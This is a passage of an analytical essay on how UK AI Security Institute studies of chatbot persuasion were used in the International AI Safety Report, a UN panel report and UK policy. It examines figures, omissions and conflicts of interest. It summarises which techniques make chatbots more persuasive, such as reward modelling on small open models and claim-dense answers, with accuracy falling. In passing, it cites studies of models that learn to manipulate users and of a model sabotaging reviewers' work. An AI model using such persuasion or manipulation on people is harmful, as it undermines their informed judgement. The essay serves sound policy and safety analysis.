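# How government studies of AI persuasion have been used in policy and international risk assessments

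## The government studies and how their use in policy can be traced

Research on AI persuasion measures how much AI systems can change what people think or do. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion before and after talking with a chatbot that researchers have instructed to argue for one side. University researchers and AI companies ran the early experiments. The British government later began contributing through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI systems and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Since 2025, AISI staff have co-authored some of the largest studies in the field, and officials, legislators and companies have had to decide how to interpret the results.

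A "government study" is any study that staff of a state body designed, funded or co-authored, even if most of its authors are academics. An academic study is written by university authors and not run by a state AI body or AI company. A developer study comes from a company that builds AI models. A minister or regulator who relies on a government study is partly citing the state's own work, and the minister may have seen the findings long before any published document mentioned them.

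### Why a safety institute studies persuasion

The UK government created AISI in November 2023 out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper ministers presented to Parliament, set out AISI's purpose and placed persuasion under two of its four priorities for testing AI systems. It listed persuasion among the abilities that malicious actors could exploit, alongside cybercrime and help with biological or chemical science, and again under "societal impacts", next to effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. This gave AISI reason to look into both propagandists who use chatbots on purpose and ordinary chatbots that shift their users' views without anyone having planned it.

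Ministers justified a public body for this work by arguing that most testing of advanced AI took place inside the companies that built it, where outsiders could not verify the results. They did not make AISI a regulator, and it does not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. Its research is supposed to "inform UK and international policymaking", so a finding about persuasion affects policy only when another body uses it.

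The UK government also promised partnerships with academics, and the persuasion studies often involve researchers who belong to both AISI and a university. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the main experiments, and Christopher Summerfield, their senior author, each list AISI and the University of Oxford as employers or affiliations. Other authors come from the London School of Economics, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Five of the best-known study's ten authors list AISI. Ethics boards at Oxford, AISI and MIT approved that study, and the team used Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. It is a government study by the definition above, though judging by its first page, a reader could fairly call it Oxford research.

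### The Levers study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), or the "Levers study", is the best-known study. It was released as a preprint, before peer review, in July 2025, and *Science* published it that December. The researchers studied which features of a chatbot, or "levers", make it persuasive.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and briefly explained why. Those in the main treatment groups then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. (The figure of 17 models given elsewhere in the paper counts distinct base models.) Conversations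 could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again. The 707 issues covered subjects such as immigration, healthcare and taxation, with positions from left and right.

The persuasion effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between people who talked with the persuasive AI and a control group that did not. It averaged 9.4 points across the study's conditions. The effect was 11.8 points for the March 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.6 points for the August 2024 release. It was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, and 9.1 points for xAI's Grok 3. All of these models date from before the summer of 2025.

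The researchers then estimated what each lever added.

| What the researchers changed | Change in persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | +2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Reward modelling, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward modelling, companies' finished models | +0.63 |
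| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Instruction to supply facts, against a basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

A static message is a single text that the reader cannot reply to, in this case 200 words written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the static message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

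Fine-tuning and reward modelling are kinds of post-training, which is training done after a model's initial training. For fine-tuning, the team gave models roughly 9,000 dialogues that had worked well in the first experiment to imitate. For reward modelling, they trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. This is probably the paper's most important result for misuse risk, since models of that size run on cheap hardware and nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

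AISI's main conclusion was that post-training matters more than model scale, meaning the computing power used in training. The evidence is good but less direct than it sounds. Reward modelling added little to the big companies' finished models. The conclusion rests mainly on a comparison of the two releases of GPT-4o, which differed by 3.5 points in a head-to-head test. That is more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI does not publish what it changed between releases, so the team assumed, based on outside estimates, that the two were equal in scale and that post-training made the difference.

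Personalisation had much less effect than public debate had led people to expect. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in two of the experiments also age, party, ideology and other details. They tried personalising through instructions, fine-tuning and reward modelling, and each method added less than one point. The amount of information mattered more. An instruction to pack the conversation with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight rhetorical strategies, while moral reframing and "deep canvassing" (drawing out a person's views before arguing) did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the correlation behind that estimate, 0.76, has an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

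Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The team used one AI model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

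In one arm, the team told a model to invent its facts. The model made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive, so the study does not show that lies persuade. The likelier explanation, which AISI also offers, is that a model making many claims runs short of good ones.

One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained. The researchers doubt that the numbers carry over to ordinary life, since participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. It is also disputed whether such laboratory effects predict anything about elections. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, reported little evidence of malicious use at scale, but called for monitoring of persuasive behaviour in future models and for safeguards to protect users and democratic processes.

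The abstract reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%" and prompting by 27%. Both are relative increases. The 27% is the increase from 8.3 points to 10.6, and the 51% is a maximum, not a typical gain. It is a mistake to report either figure as a change in people's opinions.

### Human experts, petitions and voters

The Levers study compares AI models with one another and with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who persuade for a living. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Five of the eight authors list AISI as an affiliation, and AISI also funded the work. A preprint first appeared in June 2026.

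The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Top performers in the expert groups could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The participants did not learn whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

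AI outperformed every group, beating the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. The debaters trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI in their own experiment. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not produce a statistically clear improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

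Once the AI was held to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Before that, it had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This fits the Levers result on information, and it also shows officials that the AI's advantage lies in how much text it can put in front of someone willing to read it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the humans had to type everything live, which real campaigners would not have to do.

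In the last experiment, canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for years, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

A follow-up in September 2026 found that these effects had mostly faded. The team wrote to all the participants again, and 2,782 from the opinion experiments rated the issues a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, and it measured the effect of one conversation, not of the daily chatbot use that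 is now common. Still, a policy document that quotes the immediate gap without the later one is misleading, though documents written before September 2026 could not have included the later result.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) is also a government study, although its subject and first author would fit a university project. Four of its five authors list AISI as an affiliation, one of them alongside Stanford and two alongside Oxford, and AISI's Research Assurance Board approved the work.

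Its 14,779 participants, again UK adults, talked with AI models that tried to get them to sign a real petition, using their own name and email address, on causes such as electoral reform and nuclear disarmament. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but ranked last of eight for signatures. The comparison rests on only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so it could have missed a moderate link between attitude change and signing. Still, the result matters to anyone who uses the Levers study to single out fact-heavy chatbots for concern, because this later study, which has the same lead author, did not find that the pattern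 held for action.

AISI's remaining study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), examines people who choose to consult a chatbot. It surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% had asked about current affairs or politics, which comes to 13% of eligible voters. On a separate question, 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 54% for television.

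The same paper reports randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) with a chatbot or a search engine, and rated true and false statements before and after. Research made people more accurate with either tool, and the difference between the tools was close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they conclude that chatbots inform people "to the same extent" as searching. The uncertainty around their estimate extends well beyond both ends of the range of differences they had decided in advance were too small to matter, so the results don't rule out a meaningful difference in either direction. Telling the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user's views did not change the result.

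Six of the nine authors are from the AI Security Institute (AISI), and one of those six also lists the government's AI Policy Directorate. Of the other three, one is from the directorate alone, one from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and one from Anthropic, whose model Claude was among those tested. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, published in September 2025, AISI told the public that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". About nine weeks later, the Levers study appeared in *Science* and linked persuasion to lost accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because one group was looking things up and the other was talking to chatbots built to change their minds. But politicians can quote AISI either to reassure people or to alarm them.

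### Four degrees of uptake

Uptake means the use of a finding in an official document, and it has four degrees. For example, a white paper on election security would cite the Levers study if it said that chatbots can influence opinion and put the study in a footnote. It would reuse a figure if it reported that 13% of eligible voters asked a chatbot about politics. If it asked AI companies to test every new release for persuasiveness, on the grounds that two releases of one model differed by 3.5 points, the finding would be the basis of a recommendation. If a regulator later made that test compulsory on the same grounds, the finding would be the basis of a rule or action.

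Each degree of use needs more evidence than the one before. A reference is enough to show that officials cited a study, but to show that a study led to a rule, the officials must have stated that reason somewhere. One borderline case involves AISI itself. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts under an AISI policy against sharing them with third parties. One of the two reasons they give is that transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train persuasive models, and they cite the Levers study, which had used such transcripts for that purpose. The study therefore appears to support a government body's rule, but this explanation comes from the researchers and doesn't establish that the study led to the policy.

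The use of a study is easiest to trace when later documents repeat its figures. The 13% figure was tied more closely to voting each time it was retold, although the underlying result did not change. It came from a survey question about whether people had asked a chatbot, in the past four weeks, for "information or advice" on topics including UK current affairs or political issues, so someone who asked about Brexit in mid-June counts. In their abstract, Luettgau and colleagues describe this as seeking political information relevant to an "electoral choice" in the week before the election. The AI Security Institute described it as around one in eight voters who "turned to AI chatbots for answers" as the country went to the polls. By May 2026, CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026), a campaign group's article before the Scottish and Welsh elections, was reporting that a third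 of chatbot users had sought advice "on how to vote".

### What a citation search finds and what it misses

A citation search checks published documents for a study's title, its authors, its distinctive numbers and the name of the body behind it. It can show that the people who wrote a document knew of the study by a certain date. It can also show which result they chose, whether they altered it and what they left out, such as the loss of accuracy or the fading of the effect. It cannot show that the study changed a decision, because officials often settle on a position and look for references afterwards, and a footnote added that way looks the same as one to a study that influenced them.

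The larger problem is that the studies can be used without being cited. Under its founding plan, AISI gives information to other parts of the British government, including a central unit on AI risk, and shares findings with regulators, companies and other countries when it judges that safe. It also houses the secretariat of the international scientific report on AI safety and describes itself as coordinating that report. A private briefing through any of these channels might influence policy more than a dozen citations. The voter study lists two authors from the AI Policy Directorate, so people in a policy office knew the result before anyone could have cited it.

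Officials also use findings without naming a source. A speech that warns of chatbots overwhelming voters with dubious facts may be based on the Levers study or on a university study of voter persuasion that *Nature* published in the same month, and readers can seldom tell which from the wording alone.

Changes in titles and versions also make citations harder to trace. The Levers preprint has "conversational AI" in its title, while the version in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), uses the full term, so an exact search for one title misses the other. The paper on human experts circulated in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations. The revised version has a new title and puts the figure at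 more than three times. The voter study has since moved from preprint to the journal *PNAS Nexus*. Writers may credit any of these to Oxford, to *Science*, to "government research" or to an institute that changed its name in February 2025. A careful search therefore uses researchers' names and distinctive numbers such as 76,977 as well as titles, but it still misses documents whose writers took a figure from a newspaper and credited the newspaper.

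Online searches miss minutes, drafts, security assessments and evidence that committees heard in private, as well as scanned pages whose text is not searchable. A search that finds no mention of a study is still worth reporting if the places and terms searched are recorded, because it narrows where the study could have been used openly. It is weak evidence that officials ignored the study, and weaker for AISI's work than for a university's, because AISI has more ways to share its findings with officials without publishing them.

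## The International AI Safety Report and other international scientific assessments

The best record of the Levers study's use outside Britain is the *International AI Safety Report* ("the Report"), a review of research on what advanced AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned it so that policymakers in different countries could work from the same evidence. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, and ministers planned to present it at an AI summit in India.

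### Who writes and reviews the Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. The lead writers of the 2026 edition were Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French public research institute. The writing team has more than 30 members, most from universities and think tanks. None of the named writers lists AISI as an affiliation.

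Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, to 24 senior advisers, mostly professors, and to companies and civil society groups. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union, the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), nominated the panel's members. The panel gave technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. The 18 companies on the reviewers' list include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the Report assesses. The writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate.

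The British government has a large part in producing the Report. It holds the copyright, its AI minister wrote one of the forewords, and enquiries go to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI. Nine AISI employees and five people from Mila, a Quebec research institute where Bengio works, staffed the secretariat for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers nonetheless "jointly had full discretion over its content", and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

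The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it can cite a study or reuse the study's figures, but it cannot make the study the basis of a recommendation or a rule.

### From the first edition to the second

The Levers study could not have influenced the January 2025 edition, because the writers finalised it in late 2024 and the Levers experiments began only in December of that year. The preprint appeared in July 2025, in time for a shorter document that the Report's team published in October.

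In the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, the first in a series of interim updates, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered the risks on which they saw significant new evidence: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. Persuasion was not among them. They mentioned it in one sentence of the introduction, writing that laboratory studies show AI systems getting better at influencing people's beliefs and decisions. They gave no reference and may have had the Levers study or one of many others in mind, so the sentence does not count as a citation of the Levers study.

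The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so it cites the July preprint and not the version *Science* published in December. It uses the study in section 2.1.2, which covers influence and manipulation over seven pages.

### How often the study appears

The preprint is reference 369 in the Report's list, and Bengio and colleagues cite it six times in the text of section 2.1.2. They use it as:

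- one of nine references for the claim that AI-generated content can significantly change opinions and behaviour;
- the only reference for an estimate of how much persuasiveness rises with computing power;
- one of three references for the finding that personalisation has a small effect or none;
- one of two references for the finding that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive;
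- one of four references where they ask whether AI can instil true and false beliefs equally well;
- one of four references for the finding that AI's influence can last.

The study also appears in a table of seven experiments, which the writers call a representative sample, and one of the section's two figures uses only data from the study.

The other six experiments in the table tested different things. Schoenegger and colleagues compared AI with people paid to persuade others about the answers to trivia questions. Benton and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether a model could lead people working through long documents into errors. Costello and colleagues used a chatbot to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI that suggested opinionated text. Goldstein and colleagues compared AI-written propaganda with real covert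 propaganda. The sixth experiment, also led by Kobi Hackenburg, measured how single messages from models of different sizes affected views on policy. The table below counts how often the writers cite each experiment in the section's text.

| Study | Participants | AI's effect, as the Report gives it (percentage points) | Citations in the text | Use in figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers study | 76,977 | +12 | 6 | A whole figure |
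| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 | +17 | 3 | None |
| Benton and colleagues | 108 | +40 (error rate) | 2 | None |
| Costello and colleagues | 2,190 | −16.5 | 1 | One of three sample texts in a figure |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | +13 | 1 | None |
| Single-message study led by Hackenburg | 25,982 | +9 | 1 | None |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 8,221 | +21.2 | 1 | None |

Every other source in the section has at most four in-text citations. The two with four are a 2019 article on the definition of manipulation and a 2024 paper on models that learn to manipulate users when developers train them on user feedback.

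The simplest explanation is sample size. The Levers study accounts for two thirds of the participants in the table, and the two studies that Hackenburg led account for 89%. A reviewer looking for one experiment that compares many models under the same conditions would have had few alternatives. However, the effects in the table measure different things, as the writers acknowledge, and the number of participants in a row is a poor guide to how much weight it should get.

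Each section of the Report has a passage on what has changed since January 2025. In the manipulation section, this passage describes growth in the use of chatbots and a shift in research towards flattery and emotional exploitation. It does not cite the Levers study, although that was by far the largest new experiment.

### Model scale instead of post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Their abstract stresses that, "contrary to popular concerns", post-training and prompting mattered more than model scale or personalisation. Of these findings, Bengio and colleagues gave most space to the one on scale.

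The International AI Safety Report plots persuasiveness against the computing power used to train 17 models, and states without qualification that persuasiveness rises with model scale. In a later passage on coming years, it puts the rise at about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. That number is accurate, but it is one of three that the source paper gives.

| Models included | Change in persuasion effect per tenfold increase in computing power (points) | 95% interval |
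|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The Report's 1.8 evidently comes from the middle row, which is the paper's best estimate of what computing power does by itself. The models in that row all had the same post-training, so differences in their persuasiveness are more likely to come from scale, whereas companies' finished models differ in many ways that outsiders can't see.

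The Report's figure is a poor guide to how persuasive AI will become in the next few years, which is the question the passage raises. The public uses finished models, and among those the researchers found no reliable increase in persuasiveness with scale. That estimate is imprecise, and its interval just reaches the Report's figure, so scale may still have an effect on finished models. But the difference between the two groups of models was statistically significant. The researchers' preregistered main analysis was the all-models estimate of 1.59, which they also used for their own projections.

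The slope can fit finished models badly. Outside estimates put the computing power behind xAI's Grok 3 at about 12 times that of GPT-4o, so a slope of 1.83 points per tenfold increase predicts that Grok 3 would be about 2 points more persuasive. In the experiment, it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 release of GPT-4o and only 0.4 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release.

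The comparison also depends on estimates, because OpenAI and xAI don't publish the computing power behind their models. The researchers took estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and for GPT-4.5 they multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten because industry insiders had suggested that ratio. The right-hand end of any graph of these results is therefore based on informed guesses, and the Report's caption does not mention this.

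The caption also says that people who interacted with the larger models' content were "more likely to change their beliefs", but Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far average agreement moved. That average can rise because more people change their minds or because the same number move further, and the analysis of model scale does not separate these.

The Report's emphasis on scale has a basis in the paper, where the corresponding graph is headed "Persuasiveness of conversational AI increases with model scale". The paper then argues that post-training can easily outweigh the gain from scale. The Report covers this in half a sentence, which says that training models on whether they convinced people can further increase their effect but gives no number. It mentions prompting only in the table's notes, as one of the things the study compared.

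This is odd, because the Report concludes more generally that AI's recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is in use, and less from model size alone. The Levers study would have been a good example of this trend in persuasion.

The choice between the two findings affects whom policymakers should watch. If persuasiveness depends on scale, they should watch the companies that can afford the largest training runs. But if post-training can make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one, as the Levers study found, watching those companies will miss many of the people who might misuse the technology. A policymaker who relied on the Report's figure would have reason to worry about the large companies but little reason to consider people using smaller models.

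### Where the twelve points come from

The Report's table gives the Levers study's effect as +12 percentage points, but the average effect across all the study's conditions was 9.4 points. Bengio and colleagues do not explain where the 12-point figure comes from.

The most likely source is the result for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 11.76 points. This is the only one of the paper's main results that rounds to 12. The next most persuasive model moved opinions by 10.5 points, and the researchers predicted 15.9 for the best combination of conditions.

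If that is the source, the table presents the result for the study's strongest model as the result for the whole study. The row lists all 76,977 participants and notes that the study compared many models and conditions, so a reader would reasonably take 12 points as the overall result. The March release was tested only in the third of three experiments, which had 19,812 participants spread across four models and a control group. The discrepancy is not egregious, but reporting 12 points instead of 9.4 makes the effect look more than a quarter larger.

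There is a case for using the strongest result, because risk assessors want to know what the best available system can do, and an average that includes a tiny open model from 2024 understates that. The same argument would justify using the 15.9 figure. A label such as "most persuasive model tested" would have solved the problem.

By contrast, the row's entry for the length of the interaction, "2+ turns", understates it. Participants had to complete at least two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven. A reader who saw only the table might think the study had measured the effect of a very short exchange.

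### What the writers left out

The most important omission from section 2.1.2 is the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the probable source of the Report's 12 points, than for the August 2024 release. The section does cite the study, with three others, where it says that researchers don't yet know whether AI is equally good at inducing true and false beliefs.

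Accuracy matters to the distinction between manipulation and persuasion. The table's caption describes its numbers as estimates of "model manipulation capabilities", but the Levers study measured persuasion. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as influencing them with honest and rational arguments. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the line between the two is, and say they also discuss persuasion that may be neutral or even good for people.

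The study's most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts, which looks like rational persuasion as long as the facts are true. A person who changes their mind because of false claims has not been persuaded by honest arguments, whatever the chatbot's instructions were. The accuracy results are therefore the paper's best evidence on whether its chatbots were manipulating people, and without them the caption's label has little support.

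The Report also leaves out the researchers' explanation for their results. They estimated that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with developers' own post-training. The Report's list of challenges for policymakers includes "limited evidence on what makes AI-generated content more or less manipulative". This is strictly correct, since persuasion and manipulation are different, but a policymaker would not learn from the Report how much the amount of information mattered in the largest experiment.

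The advantage of conversation over static messages gets little attention too. The Report only notes that the study compared them.

The International AI Safety Report says there is limited systematic evidence of widespread or effective AI manipulation outside the laboratory. It gives reasons why persuasion might be harder there: distributing a message often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose by changing a belief that matters to them, and they hear competing views. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Meta has reported that AI-generated material made up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on its platforms.

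Hackenburg and colleagues had been similarly cautious about their own work, and suggested that there may also be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. The International AI Safety Report cites other sources for its cautions, so readers can't tell that the researchers behind the largest experiment share them.

Little of this appears in the parts of the Report that busy readers are most likely to see. The executive summary's sentence on persuasion experiments says that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs. That conclusion must rest on other studies, because the Levers study had no human persuaders, as the table shows. The Report's list of seven key developments since January 2025 does not include persuasion.

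### Marks for company research, none for government research

The Report's reference list uses asterisks to mark sources with ties to the AI industry. According to the October 2025 update, a reference gets an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half its authors list a for-profit AI company as their affiliation. In the 2026 table, Benton and colleagues' sabotage experiment has an asterisk because it came from Anthropic. The Levers study has no asterisk.

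The Report's reference list has no equivalent mark for government research. The Levers study, a preprint in that list, would just meet the industry rule's threshold of one half if the rule applied to state bodies, because five of its ten authors list AISI as an affiliation. Two of those five also list Oxford, and the rule does not specify how to count authors with two affiliations.

The Report cites the study as "Hackenburg et al.", in the same way it cites other studies. It lists AISI in the secretariat, and the British minister's foreword describes AISI as one of the institutions driving AI research forward. Section 2.1.2 does not mention that AISI also helped produce the study, which is the section's most cited source. The preprint lists AISI as the first affiliation on its first page.

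There is a reasonable case for treating company and government research differently. A company that publishes research on its own products has money at stake, whereas AISI sells nothing and has no obvious interest in whether chatbots are persuasive. A mark for government research might also have to cover work by public research institutes and funding agencies, which could make it so common that readers ignored it. But AISI does have an interest in showing that its research matters, and here it both produced evidence and helped organise the review that assessed it. One line in the section disclosing this would have been enough.

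### Overlaps between the study and the Report

Three of the Levers study's ten authors are listed as contributors to the Report. Helen Margetts, a professor at Oxford, is one of its 24 senior advisers, a role she also held for the October 2025 update. Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt (Stanford, according to the Levers paper) are listed as informal reviewers. None of the three is on the writing team.

The section cites four papers with Hackenburg as first author, a total of ten times. Margetts co-wrote three of them. Summerfield has no listed role in the Report, but the section also has three citations to an article he co-wrote on relationships between people and AI.

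The section also cites work by other contributors to the report. Cameron Jones, a member of the writing group, co-wrote two papers on AI persuasion and deception that the section cites twice each. It also cites an article by Prunkl, one of the lead writers, twice. The informal reviewers include Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who co-wrote a university study of GPT-4's persuasiveness, and at least two other people whose work the section cites. In a small field, it is hard to find qualified reviewers who have not written part of the evidence, and excluding those who have would probably make the review worse.

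The Levers study stands apart because some of its authors worked for the body that staffed the secretariat. The lists show who had the opportunity to influence the text, but not what anyone wrote or changed. The secretariat is separate from the writing team, and Bengio and colleagues attribute full discretion to the writers. The Report also emphasises the result on scale that the Levers study had played down. Hackenburg and Hewitt may not have seen that passage, may not have minded, or may have objected without success. Judging whether these ties explain the space that the study received would require looking at how the Report and other documents treated comparable academic work.

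### The United Nations panel

The UN now has its own scientific body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The UN published the panel's *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva, and the panel plans a fuller report next year. Its 40 members come from every region of the world, serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to a Reuters account in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

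The UN panel has a wider remit than the International AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, child safety, and "human rights, information and democracy". Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition of the Report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's work. A study of how chatbots change political opinions could fall within the scope of either.

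According to press accounts, the UN panel concludes that AI makes it easier "to produce and target persuasive content at scale" (The Standard) and that this contributes to a gradual erosion of trust and democratic debate. This argument does not need the Levers study, because it depends on persuasive content being cheap to produce and easy to distribute, whereas the study measured what happens when a person talks with a chatbot. The two differ on targeting, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals added less than half a point on average.

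The panel's claim is also about society as a whole, so no experiment on individual conversations could establish it. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for a Report that cites the Levers study six times in one section, so someone on the panel very likely knew of the research. That doesn't mean the panel used it, and the press coverage doesn't show which studies the panel relied on for its statement on persuasion.

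A related claim is known from only one source, The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026), an openly hostile article that attacks "unelected globalists" but quotes the panel directly. It reports that the panel wrote of documented cases in which AI-generated deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or recordings of real people, had heavily influenced elections. The panel cited an article from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. According to The Sociable, the Brennan Center article says that nobody has identified a direct, quantifiable impact on election results. If this account is accurate, the panel claimed more than its source did, and it relied on a commentary where readers might have expected a study.

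At the press conference, Ressa went further than the text. The Sociable reports that, after saying the panel made no policy recommendations, she argued that governments should "regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself" instead of policing individual posts. A finding that post-training and instructions determine how persuasive a chatbot is would support her, because it concerns how companies build chatbots rather than any particular message. But she cites no research in the remarks the article quotes, so her proposal can't be counted as a use of the Levers study.

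### The OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, nominated a member of the 2026 Report's Expert Advisory Panel. It also developed the four scenarios the Report uses for what AI might be capable of by 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. The scenarios concern AI's abilities in general, and the Report does not apply them to persuasion.

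The manipulation section says that risks could increase sharply through training and users' dependence on AI, or level off because of real-world complications, but doesn't say which is more likely. The OECD's scenarios make the same kind of distinction for capabilities. A future edition could in principle use the Levers study's estimates for scale and post-training to put rough numbers on such scenarios, although the study warns that the upper limit of AI persuasion is unknown.

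The OECD is therefore indirectly connected to the persuasion studies. Its nominee sat on the panel that reviewed the Report's consolidated draft. The Report features the Levers study prominently and includes the OECD's scenarios in another chapter.

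## The United Kingdom's government and Parliament

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the "Trends Report"), which covers two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI wrote it for governments, companies and the public. It includes results from the Levers study and from the study of voters and chatbots, so officials can learn about AISI's persuasion research without reading a scientific paper.

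AISI gave persuasion a minor place in the document. The introduction to the chapter on risky capabilities lists persuasion, chemistry and biology, and cyber as domains "critical to security and innovation", but the chapter itself leaves out persuasion. The persuasion results come three chapters later, under "societal impacts", next to emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI agents in finance, although AISI's founding plan had also treated persuasion as a misuse risk. The executive summary has one sentence on persuasion and doesn't include it in the list of "key capability milestones".

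### How AISI summarised its own findings

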